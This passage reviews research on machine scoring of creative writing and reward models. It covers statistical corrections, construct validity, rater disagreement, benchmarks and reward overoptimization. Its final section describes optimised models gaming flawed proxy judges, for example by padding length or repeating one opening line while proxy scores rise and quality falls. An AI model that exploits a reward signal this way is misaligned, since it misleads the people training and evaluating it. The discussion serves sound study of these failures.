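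The reward model had trained only on stories that people posted before 2023, so the researchers also tested it on new machine-written ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Then 46 people in the United States and Britain compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

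These figures suggest that the scores carry only a little information about machine-written stories. If 64 scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.7 standard deviations apart, roughly four times the gap between two stories picked at random. If people's preferences depend on the gap as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a 57-to-41 split at the extremes means that people would agree with the scores on only about 52% of random pairs.

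The drop from 78% to 57% comes partly from how the researchers measured agreement. The 78% is agreement with Reddit votes, which combine many readers' opinions, while the 57% is agreement with individual choices, which are harder to predict. Stories by the same chatbot may also be more alike than stories by different people. Still, 78% agreement on stories by people is poor evidence of how well a model can pick out a chatbot's best work.

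### Correcting averages with a rated sample

When researchers only need to compare groups, they can correct for this kind of error without knowing whether length, style or something else causes it. They have people rate a random sample of each group's responses, calculate how far the model's scores are from the human ones, and adjust the group's average:

corrected average = model's average for the group + average of (human score − model's score) in the rated sample

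With invented numbers for a chatbot and a group of students, the calculation looks like this:

| | Chatbot | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| Average human score minus model's score | −1.30 | −0.95 |
| Corrected average | 2.01 | 2.08 |

The model scored the chatbot 0.28 points above the students. After correction, the students are 0.07 points ahead. The model overrated both groups, but it overrated the chatbot by 0.35 points more, which put the chatbot ahead.

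The statistical method behind this correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older techniques for surveys. They also show how to calculate a margin of error. If people rate n responses and the model alone scores another N, the 95% margin for a group's average is

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model's score − human score) ÷ n + variance of model's scores ÷ N)

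Suppose people rate 200 responses from each group, while the model alone scores another 3,500 from the chatbot and 1,300 from the students. In both groups, the standard deviation is 0.4 for the differences between human and model scores and 0.3 for the model's scores. The margin of error is then 0.06 for the chatbot's average and 0.08 for the difference between the groups. The students' lead of 0.07 could therefore be due to chance, but the chatbot's original lead of 0.28 is too far outside the margin to be right.

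Rating 600 responses from each group would shrink the margin to 0.05, enough to support the new order. Each rater would need less than two and a half hours at the rate Forthmann and colleagues assumed, 500 responses an hour.

The researchers could also ignore the model and average only the human ratings in the sample. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, 200 per group give a margin of 0.10 for the difference, compared with 0.08 with the model's help. Reaching 0.08 without the model would take about 295 human ratings per group. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a larger reduction when they used image recognition to test whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels with the predictions and 449 without. In all their applications, treating the predictions as measurements gave a range that missed the true value.

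A poor model can make the corrected average less certain than a plain average of the human ratings. Numbers close to those for Ocsai in the Italian study would be a standard deviation of 0.25 for the human ratings, 0.55 for the model's scores, and a correlation of 0.28 between them. The differences between the two then have a standard deviation of 0.54, so the corrected average would be about twice as uncertain as the plain one.

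Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by letting the quality of the predictions decide how much they count:

corrected average = human average in the sample + weight × (model's average for the other responses − model's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased result even if the model is biased, and that the right weight does at least as well as human ratings alone.

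When the model has scored far more responses than people have rated, the best weight reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share equal to the square of the correlation (r²). A correlation of 0.8 saves 64% of the ratings, 0.59 saves 35% and 0.28 only 8%. Researchers can use this to decide whether an automatic scorer is worth using. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a fuller method for calculating how many human ratings a study needs to reach a chosen precision.

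For the correction to work, researchers must draw the rated sample at random from the group whose average they want to correct. If people rated only the students' responses and the researchers used the students' gap for both groups, the chatbot's average would be 3.31 − 0.95 = 2.36, and the chatbot would wrongly stay in first place. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the rated responses to come from a different mix than the rest, but researchers must know how the mixes differ, and the same text must get the same rating in both. The method can't make up for a lack of long answers in the rated sample.

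The rated responses must also be new to the model. If it had trained on them, its errors on the sample would be too small and the correction would be too weak. Public datasets are therefore a risky source of ratings for correcting Ocsai 2. The raters should not know whether a person or a chatbot wrote each response, since that could change their ratings.

Most versions of the method also assume that researchers choose which responses to rate without looking at earlier ratings, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Researchers who notice a few badly misjudged responses and then look for more like them need one of the newer versions, which account for such choices.

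Even a perfect correction fixes only averages. Subtracting 1.30 from each of the chatbot's scores leaves their order unchanged, so if a padded description of a paperweight scored above a brief but clever idea, it would still rank higher.

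## What a predicted creativity score leaves out

A model that matched its raters on every response might still not measure creativity. A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. Guesses of people's weights based only on their heights would correlate with the real weights and stay the same from day to day, but they would miss whatever makes one person heavier than another of the same height. A creativity score can likewise agree well with ratings and leave out part of what people mean by creativity. Testing the score on more responses rated by the same people won't reveal the missing part if their ratings leave it out too.

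### What raters look for

Researchers usually define creativity as originality combined with effectiveness. Eating pasta with a fork is effective but not original, using the fork as an umbrella is original but not effective, and using it to draw furrows in a seed tray is arguably both. The philosopher Margaret Boden offers a well-known alternative definition, in which a creative idea must be novel, surprising and valuable.

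The ratings that train creativity scorers rarely cover all of this. The usual guide for the Alternate Uses Task mentions uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, but not whether the use would work. The template for CLAUS describes its target as "surprising, creative, unexpected, or interesting", and a response could be any one of these without being the others.

The trait that judges scored also varies within Ocsai's training data. *MUSESCORER* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) describes four public datasets that the 2023 Ocsai paper also used. Judges scored "creative quality" in three of them and originality in the fourth. A model trained on the pooled scores predicts a mixture of the two, and a user who sees a 3.4 can't tell how much of each it reflects.

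### One clever idea, given a thousand times

Novelty depends on what other people have already said, and a rating model whose only input is the item and the response lacks this information. Suppose it gives the ant bridge 4.2 out of 5. If a thousand pupils then hand in the same idea in the same words, perhaps because they all found it on the same website, the model gives each of them 4.2. A person marking all the responses would probably find the idea less impressive as it kept recurring.

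Whether 4.2 is the wrong score depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to measure ability, a constant score is reasonable, because pupils who each thought of the ant bridge alone showed the same inventiveness, and it would be odd to mark one down for what strangers wrote. But a toy company looking for an idea that its competitors don't have would want to know that a thousand people had already suggested the ant bridge.

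Retraining only partly solves the problem. Suppose people gave the ant bridge an average of 4.2 in the old data and 2.2 in the new, collected after the idea had become a cliché. A model trained on equal amounts of both will predict about 3.2, which is too low for the early pupils and too high for the late ones. To do better, the model would need extra information, such as the date or the number of people who have given the idea.

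### Counting how often an idea appears

Psychologists have long used frequency-based scoring, which measures originality directly by counting how many people in a sample gave each idea. Someone first has to decide which responses express the same idea, and this takes many hours in a large sample. For example, "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" count as the same idea even though they share only one word stem.

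MuseScorer, the system that Bangash and colleagues built, automates the grouping. It handles one response at a time:

- A search program finds the ten existing groups whose wording is closest to the new response.
- A general language model decides whether the response rephrases any of them.
- If it does, the response joins that group. If not, it starts a new one.

The program can then score each idea from the size of its group. The researchers tried several formulas, including one minus the share of people who gave the idea, one divided by the number of people who gave it, and a system of points. An idea gets 3 points if at most 1% of people gave it, 2 points up to 3%, 1 point up to 10%, and otherwise none. For a sample of 5,000 people, the formulas compare with a rating model's score as follows:

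| People who gave the ant bridge | Rating model | 1 − share of people | 1 ÷ number of people | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.9998 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0 |

An idea's score depends heavily on the formula. If a fifth of the sample gave an idea, it still scores 0.80 under one formula but almost nothing under the others. Bangash and colleagues found the points system the most robust.

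The researchers tested the grouping on 5,703 ideas from 109 people, which two trained assistants had sorted by hand. The assistants' groupings agreed at 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. MuseScorer, using Meta's Llama 3.3, agreed with one assistant at 0.59, while the best conventional clustering program reached 0.39. The researchers then used the groups to score each person. The scores from MuseScorer's groups correlated at 0.89 with those from the same assistant's groups, higher than the 0.77 between the two assistants.

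The two sets of scores were highly correlated but differed in level, by an average of 1.42 points on a scale from 0 to 15. How original people appear therefore depends on how finely someone divides the ideas into groups. The assistants differed on this, with one making about 400 groups per task and the other about 231.

The method needs no ratings, so the researchers could check its scores independently against people's judgements. Across the four public datasets, the correlation with each person's average rating ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. It was lowest in the dataset where judges were told to reward uncommon responses, so even those judges were rating much more than rarity. *MUSERAG* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that models trained on ratings "typically approximate human ratings and not social rarity".

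People with higher originality scores also tended to describe themselves as more creative (a correlation of 0.34 in one dataset) and to invent better metaphors (0.17 and 0.25 in two datasets). These correlations are weak, but construct validity requires this kind of evidence, which connects the score to something other than another rating of the same responses.

Frequency-based scoring has its own weakness in that an idea can be rare because it is bad. If only one person in 5,000 suggests "parliament" as a use for a shovel, that response gets 3 points, the same as a brilliant idea that only one person had. A typing error that the language model can't match to any group would also get 3 points.

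The score also depends on the sample. In the group of 109, an idea that only one person gave comes from 0.9% of people and earns 3 points. In a class of 30, an idea that only one pupil gave comes from 3.3% of the class and earns 1 point, the most any idea could earn. A teacher would need to add the class's responses to a larger collection and decide whose ideas belong in it.

Researchers could combine a rating model, which estimates how clever an idea is, with a frequency count, which shows how many people have had it. But the model's estimate would still reflect its raters' taste.

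### Experts and ordinary readers

That taste can decide whether people or machines score higher. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. The researchers had 431 stories after removing those that were too short or too long.

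Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing acted as the experts and rated every story. The researchers also recruited 96 ordinary readers, who rated 273 of the stories, with five readers for each. Three prompted language models rated all 431. Nobody told the human raters who had written what. The average creativity ratings, out of 5, were:

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by language models |
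|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Ordinary readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Prompted language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The researchers tested which measurable features of the stories predicted each group's ratings. For ordinary readers and language models, the strongest positive predictor was the number of different words. For experts, it was how much a story's meaning differed from that of the other stories based on the same three words. The machine stories were longer and more alike, so these results may partly reflect whether each group preferred human or machine stories.

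Expertise may not be the only reason the experts and ordinary readers disagreed. The experts read all 431 stories, while each ordinary reader saw about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Someone who reads hundreds of stories will recognise such a phrase as a formula, though a reader of 14 may find it charming. The experts also correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote a story 94% of the time, so they may have marked down stories they recognised as machine-written. Ordinary readers were correct 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories.

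Suppose one company trains a rating model on the experts' scores and another trains one on the ordinary readers' scores. Each model might agree well with its own raters on held-out stories, yet the two would rank human and machine authors in opposite orders. Consistency among raters doesn't show which ranking is right, either. The three prompted language models agreed with each other more closely than the ordinary readers did, but their scores contradicted the experts'.

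Professional judges don't always agree. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had ten people with a background in creative writing apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, with three judges per story. Stories by professional authors passed 85% of the tests, and stories by three language models passed between 9% and 30%. The judges agreed only moderately on individual tests, with a kappa of 0.41. Their total scores correlated at 0.69, so they often agreed that a story was good but disagreed about which tests it passed.

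The machine stories in both studies came from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models write. The disagreement between different kinds of readers matters more here, because anyone who trains a rating model has to choose whose ratings to use.

### Creativity and enjoyment

People can also admire a story's creativity without liking it. For *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment* (2026), Sathya, Huang and Cheng had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 stories in four styles: surreal, melancholic, witty and clinical. Each of 115 readers read one story and rated its creativity and their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

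Ratings for creativity and enjoyment correlated at 0.76. Sixteen readers (14%) found their story creative but didn't enjoy it much, and only four had the opposite reaction. This imbalance mostly reflects the fact that more readers gave high ratings for creativity (64) than for enjoyment (52).

The researchers argue that the two ratings depend on different features. In their analysis, creativity was associated with fresh vocabulary, surprise and an original plot, while enjoyment was associated with staying on topic and an engaging style. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), a companion paper on the same readers, instead reports that empathy with the characters was the strongest predictor of enjoyment. Such rankings are unreliable because there were only 115 readers and the 11 questions about each story overlapped.

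*Know Your Author* (2026) gives a similar picture of how closely the ratings are linked. Its participants read a story by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rated its creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it, and how likely they were to recommend it. The four ratings had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely several ratings move together, of 0.918. For four ratings, this implies

average correlation = 0.918 ÷ (4 − 3 × 0.918) = 0.74

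Both studies therefore suggest that creativity and enjoyment share a little over half their variation (0.75² = 56%). A creativity score is a fair guide to whether readers will like a story, but a company that cares about enjoyment would do better to collect enjoyment ratings.

People also change their ratings of creativity when they think about them. Sathya and colleagues' readers rated a story's creativity, answered the 11 questions about it, and then rated its creativity again. Although the survey typically took under five minutes, 41 readers raised their rating and 18 lowered it. On average, ratings rose by 0.30 points for the clinical stories and fell by 0.21 for the melancholic ones. A model trained on the first ratings would therefore learn a somewhat different standard from one trained on the second.

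The readers agreed least about stories with middling averages, partly because ratings can't vary much when the average is close to 7. A predicted 4.5 may therefore represent a story that some readers loved and others disliked.

### Good writing without obvious mistakes

The question of what a model has learned also applies to reward models for chatbots. People usually prefer correct answers, so a reward model can reach high pairwise accuracy by detecting errors, without learning anything about style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark built to remove this shortcut.

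Twenty language models wrote responses to creative tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews. The researchers removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant truly creative. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least 1, and the responses were similar in length. This produced 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

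The researchers tested four scalar reward models, which output a single number for each text, and three generative ones, which reason in writing before they choose. The table gives each model's pairwise accuracy as a percentage.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
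| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing, whereas reward models have reached 95% on RewardBench, a benchmark that emphasises safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging creative writing may require a model to reason first.

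The evidence that reasoning makes models better judges is weaker than it looks. The researchers contrast 52.7% accuracy for scalar models with 81.8% for generative ones, but the higher figure comes from one model in one language. The three generative models averaged 64.6% across both languages, and two of them did no better in English than the best scalar model. Prompted judges that reasoned at length had no consistent advantage over those that didn't. In LitBench, training a judge to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy.

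There also seems to be a mistake in the published results. The English figures for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B match in seven of the eight genres and in the average and spread. Two unrelated models would hardly match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a faulty copy of the other. Leaving out either row would raise the scalar average only to 53.5%, which doesn't affect the main finding.

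The researchers also stress how much each model's accuracy varied between genres. One scalar model was right on 18.2% of pairs of Chinese poems and another on 81.8%. These percentages correspond to 2 and 9 out of 11, and nearly all the other results for Chinese poetry are also multiples of one eleventh. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random could easily get 3 or 8 right. Much of the variation may therefore be noise.

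A simpler explanation for the low scores is that nobody had trained these models on literary preferences. AceMath, for example, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning. The LitBench reward model, which is also scalar, was trained on readers' votes for stories and reached 78%. If training data explain the difference, scalar models can learn literary taste from examples. But the benchmarks also contain different kinds of text, since LitBench uses stories by Reddit users and the other uses texts by language models. Fine-tuning a scalar model on some of the annotators' choices and testing it on the rest would help separate these explanations.

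The texts the annotators preferred were still longer on average, at 1,450 words against 840 in English, although the medians were closer (962 and 792). A model that simply favoured long texts would probably have scored above 50%, so a preference for length can't explain the failures, but it may have helped the best model. The English labels also came from a pool of four annotators, so a model could fail this test and still agree with many other readers.

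### Prompted judges and the word "creative"

Ying and colleagues also tested 14 prompted judges, which averaged 53.9%. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) looks more closely at what such a judge scores highly. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 people, from students to professors, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 rated the same stories on the same qualities, one quality at a time.

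The human readers scored the human and machine stories almost equally, giving them 3.16 and 3.27 respectively for creativity. Of the 11 differences, only those in elaboration and, surprisingly, authenticity were statistically significant, and both favoured the machines. Llama's scores were much higher. It gave every machine story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, while the human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity and 4.68 for originality.

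Llama's scores also did little to identify the better human stories. Kendall's tau between its scores and the readers' was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and only 0.01 for surprise, which is almost no agreement in rank. The readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings of novelty and surprise, while Llama's correlated most with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

The researchers call the preference for machine stories self-preference, but none of the five writers was a Llama model, so a general preference for machine-written prose is a better description. Each story also had only about two human ratings, which limits how well any judge could agree with them. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian, and Gemini's translation may have made the human stories sound more like the machine ones. Noisy ratings alone probably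 don't explain the 0.01 for surprise, since the same readers' ratings of elaboration produced 0.31.

Tutone's study used a single judge that hadn't been trained on ratings, so it doesn't show that fine-tuned scorers have the same faults. Luchini and colleagues' fine-tuned models, for example, reached correlations above 0.7 with human ratings of stories. But Tutone's results suggest that giving a model a definition of surprise may not be enough for it to recognise surprise as readers do.

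A simpler check is whether a judge can tell a story from nonsense. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) shuffled the words in each of 60 very short stories, then asked language models to choose between each story and its shuffled copy. The judges came from two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The researchers tested each family before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story.

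| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three later stages | 47–48% | 97–98% |
| Zephyr, raw model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after learning from preferences | 40% | 98% |

A judge needed at least 80% to pass. All seven passed when asked which text was better, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative. Most of them tended to pick whichever text came first. The Zephyr judge that scored 13% instead chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". If so, its choices had the same flaw as frequency-based scoring, because scrambled text is extremely rare but has no merit.

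These models have only seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current chatbots, which might pass the check easily. Their failure on scrambled text also doesn't mean their choices between real stories were meaningless. The test is still worth copying, because it takes minutes and needs no human ratings. A laboratory could scramble a few hundred responses and see whether its rating model's scores fall. If they don't, the scores reflect something other than whether an idea makes sense.

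The researchers also tried to write stories that were less predictable but just as good. When they made the model choose its words more randomly, the stories became less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a river appears on a map, then has not existed for centuries, then seems to have vanished from the map. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story more creative in six. A scorer may therefore be right to mark down unusual writing when that writing is also confused.

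### Human raters' own limits

Human ratings can fail as measures of creativity for many of the same reasons. The ordinary readers in the five-sentence study rewarded a wide vocabulary much as the language models did, and about half of Sathya and colleagues' readers changed their minds within minutes. A rater may also score the ant bridge differently when tired, whereas a rating model gives the same text the same score each time.

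This consistency makes the score useful for comparing averages, even if it leaves something out. Suppose a school gives its pupils the same test before and after a course, and the average originality score rises. The score may not reflect whether the ideas would work, but that is true of both tests, so the rise is still some evidence that the pupils' ideas became more original. The comparison fails if the course changed a feature that wrongly raises the score, for example by encouraging pupils to write longer answers.

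An incomplete score can also save work when people make the final choice. Suppose a model's scores and the raters' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.7. If a competition's organisers discard the half of the entries with the lowest predicted scores, they keep about 95% of the entries the raters would have put in their top tenth, and the raters have half as much to read. If the organisers keep only the model's top tenth, they lose more than half of those entries.

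## What happens when the predicted score is optimised

When a psychologist averages a rating model's scores over 500 students, many of the model's errors cancel out, but this doesn't happen when a company has a chatbot write 64 stories and publishes the one with the highest score. That story usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the model overrates it, so choosing texts by score also favours those the model overrates.

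Training a chatbot on the scores has a stronger effect. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, a reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model slightly overrates stories that begin with rain, the chatbot will begin slightly more stories with rain after one training step, and perhaps most of them after a thousand. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

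### The best of 64 stories

Suppose the quality of a chatbot's stories follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rating model gives each story a score equal to its quality plus an error, and the error follows the same curve but is independent of quality. The score then correlates with quality at 0.71, which makes this a decent rating model by the usual standards.

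The two variances add up to 2, which gives the scores a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 64 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.34 standard deviations above the mean:

highest score = 2.34 × √2 = 3.31

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, or about 1.65. The company's chosen story is therefore about 1.65 better than a random one, which is half the gain indicated by its score. A perfect judge would have found a story with a quality of 2.34.

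Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that, when errors are bell-shaped, selecting for a high score raises quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 64 stories would score 5.23, but only 1.05 of that would be quality. Choosing from more stories still improves quality. With the original error, choosing from 4,096 stories instead of 64 raises both quality and error to about 2.56.

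In this example, halving every score corrects the inflation, making the winner's score equal its expected quality. A model that minimises squared error would make this correction by itself, since it predicts the average rating for texts of each kind. But it learns those averages from its training data, and the highest-scoring of several thousand texts may be unlike anything in that data.

### Errors with heavy tails

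The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Statisticians say that a distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. One example is the Pareto distribution. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the typical largest value among many draws from it:

typical largest error ≈ smallest error × (number of draws ÷ 0.69)^(1/α)

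The number α sets how quickly large errors become rare. If α is 3 and the smallest error is 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, a little less than in the first example. Yet the largest of 64 errors is typically about 4.5, and the largest of 4,096 is about 18. Under the bell curve, the averages are 2.3 and 3.6. Quality still follows a bell curve, so the highest-scoring of 4,096 stories nearly always has an unusually large error and is barely better than a random story.

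*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with independent, heavy-tailed errors, the expected quality of the selected texts falls back to the overall average as selection becomes stricter. If the errors have light tails, expected quality keeps rising. The paper also examines scores from two open reward models. On 16,000 answers by a Llama chatbot, one model's scores looked roughly bell-shaped, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. Both reward models are now old, and the shape of the scores is only indirect evidence about the errors.

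Real errors probably also depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors fall on the worst texts, so strict selection drives quality down to its minimum instead of back to the average. A judge makes errors of this sort if it scores unusual text as creative and rates a story higher when its words are scrambled.

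### A gold model in place of people

To see when optimisation stops helping, researchers need to measure the texts' real quality at many points during training. Collecting that many human ratings is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. They used its preferences to train a smaller reward model, the proxy. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against the proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers improved.

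In Gao and colleagues' experiments at OpenAI, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers usually trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs of answers, then used them either to pick the best of many answers or to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs hardly beat chance.

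The researchers plotted the gold score against drift, meaning how far the optimised chatbot's choices have moved from those of the original. They measured drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every text the same probability. For picking the best of n answers,

drift = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The best of 64 has a drift of 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17. Writing d for the square root of drift, the gold score closely followed

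gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the Pareto formula.) The score peaks when d is α ÷ 2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
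| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Independent bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall, since quality never declines in the best-of-64 example. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers that lie outside the proxy's training range. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised chatbots give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

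In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra training data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. As they increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the highest gold score rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth, since 500 times as much data raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

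Neither experiment tested the results on people. A gold model also can't reveal faults it shares with the proxy. If both overrate long stories, the gold score will keep rising as the stories get longer.

### Training story writers on a judge's choices

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind in creative writing. The researchers used Qwen3, a family of open models, for every role. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version as the gold judge on 21,000 of LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained proxy judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

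The proxy judges came in two versions at each size. One gave only a verdict and was trained to imitate the gold judge's labels. The other wrote out its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. The reasoning version was more accurate on the test pairs at every size, and reached 83% with 4 billion parameters.

The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared them in both orders, and training made the model more likely to produce the preferred stories and less likely to produce the others. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some stories for the gold judge to compare.

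They turned its choices into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−A's lead ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons. The table shows the lead of the best version of a writer trained by a verdict-only judge over the best version trained by a reasoning judge of the same size. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

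| Writer | Judge | Verdict-only judge's lead in Elo | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the judges that were less accurate on fixed pairs produced the better writer in seven of the eight settings, though three of the ranges for the difference include zero. The ranges also don't account for how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

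Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers saved one reasoning judge at several stages of its own training. Training with the version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

One possible reason is that accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its mistakes favour the same kind of story. Suppose one judge is wrong on 20% of pairs at random, and another is wrong on only 10%, always because it prefers a story that opens with a dream. The first judge's mistakes favour no particular kind of story, so their effects on the writer largely cancel out. The second judge's mistakes all teach the writer to open with dreams, and as it does so more often, there are more pairs on which that judge can be wrong. Raychev and colleagues note that equally accurate judges can affect training differently,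 but they didn't measure whether this caused their results.

In one run, a writer and a reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. The writer's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that gap, the gold judge would choose the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. Over the same period, the training judge's rating of the writer rose from 1,808 to about 1,970, so a company watching only that rating would have seen steady progress. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the gold rating was still 577 ten steps before the end.

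High gold ratings could also hide repetition. After the 4-billion-parameter writer trained with a verdict-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from its highest-rated version had the same opening line. A judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect repetition across pairs.

No human judged any of the writers' stories. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model, so it may simply have the same biases as the verdict-only proxies. As a check, the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from each kind of training. It chose the verdict-only story in 42 pairs, close to an even split. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge's accuracy on old stories poorly predicts how the gold judge will rate the writers trained against it, but weak evidence that readers would prefer the verdict-only writers.

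### Training that human readers liked

Optimising for creativity can work. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a judge model partly on more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The model writes an analysis before choosing between two stories. On 500 further pairs, it agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a reward model that outputs a single number.

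The researchers then used the judge to train a story writer with 72 billion parameters, and human evaluators compared its stories with others on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained on the single-number reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
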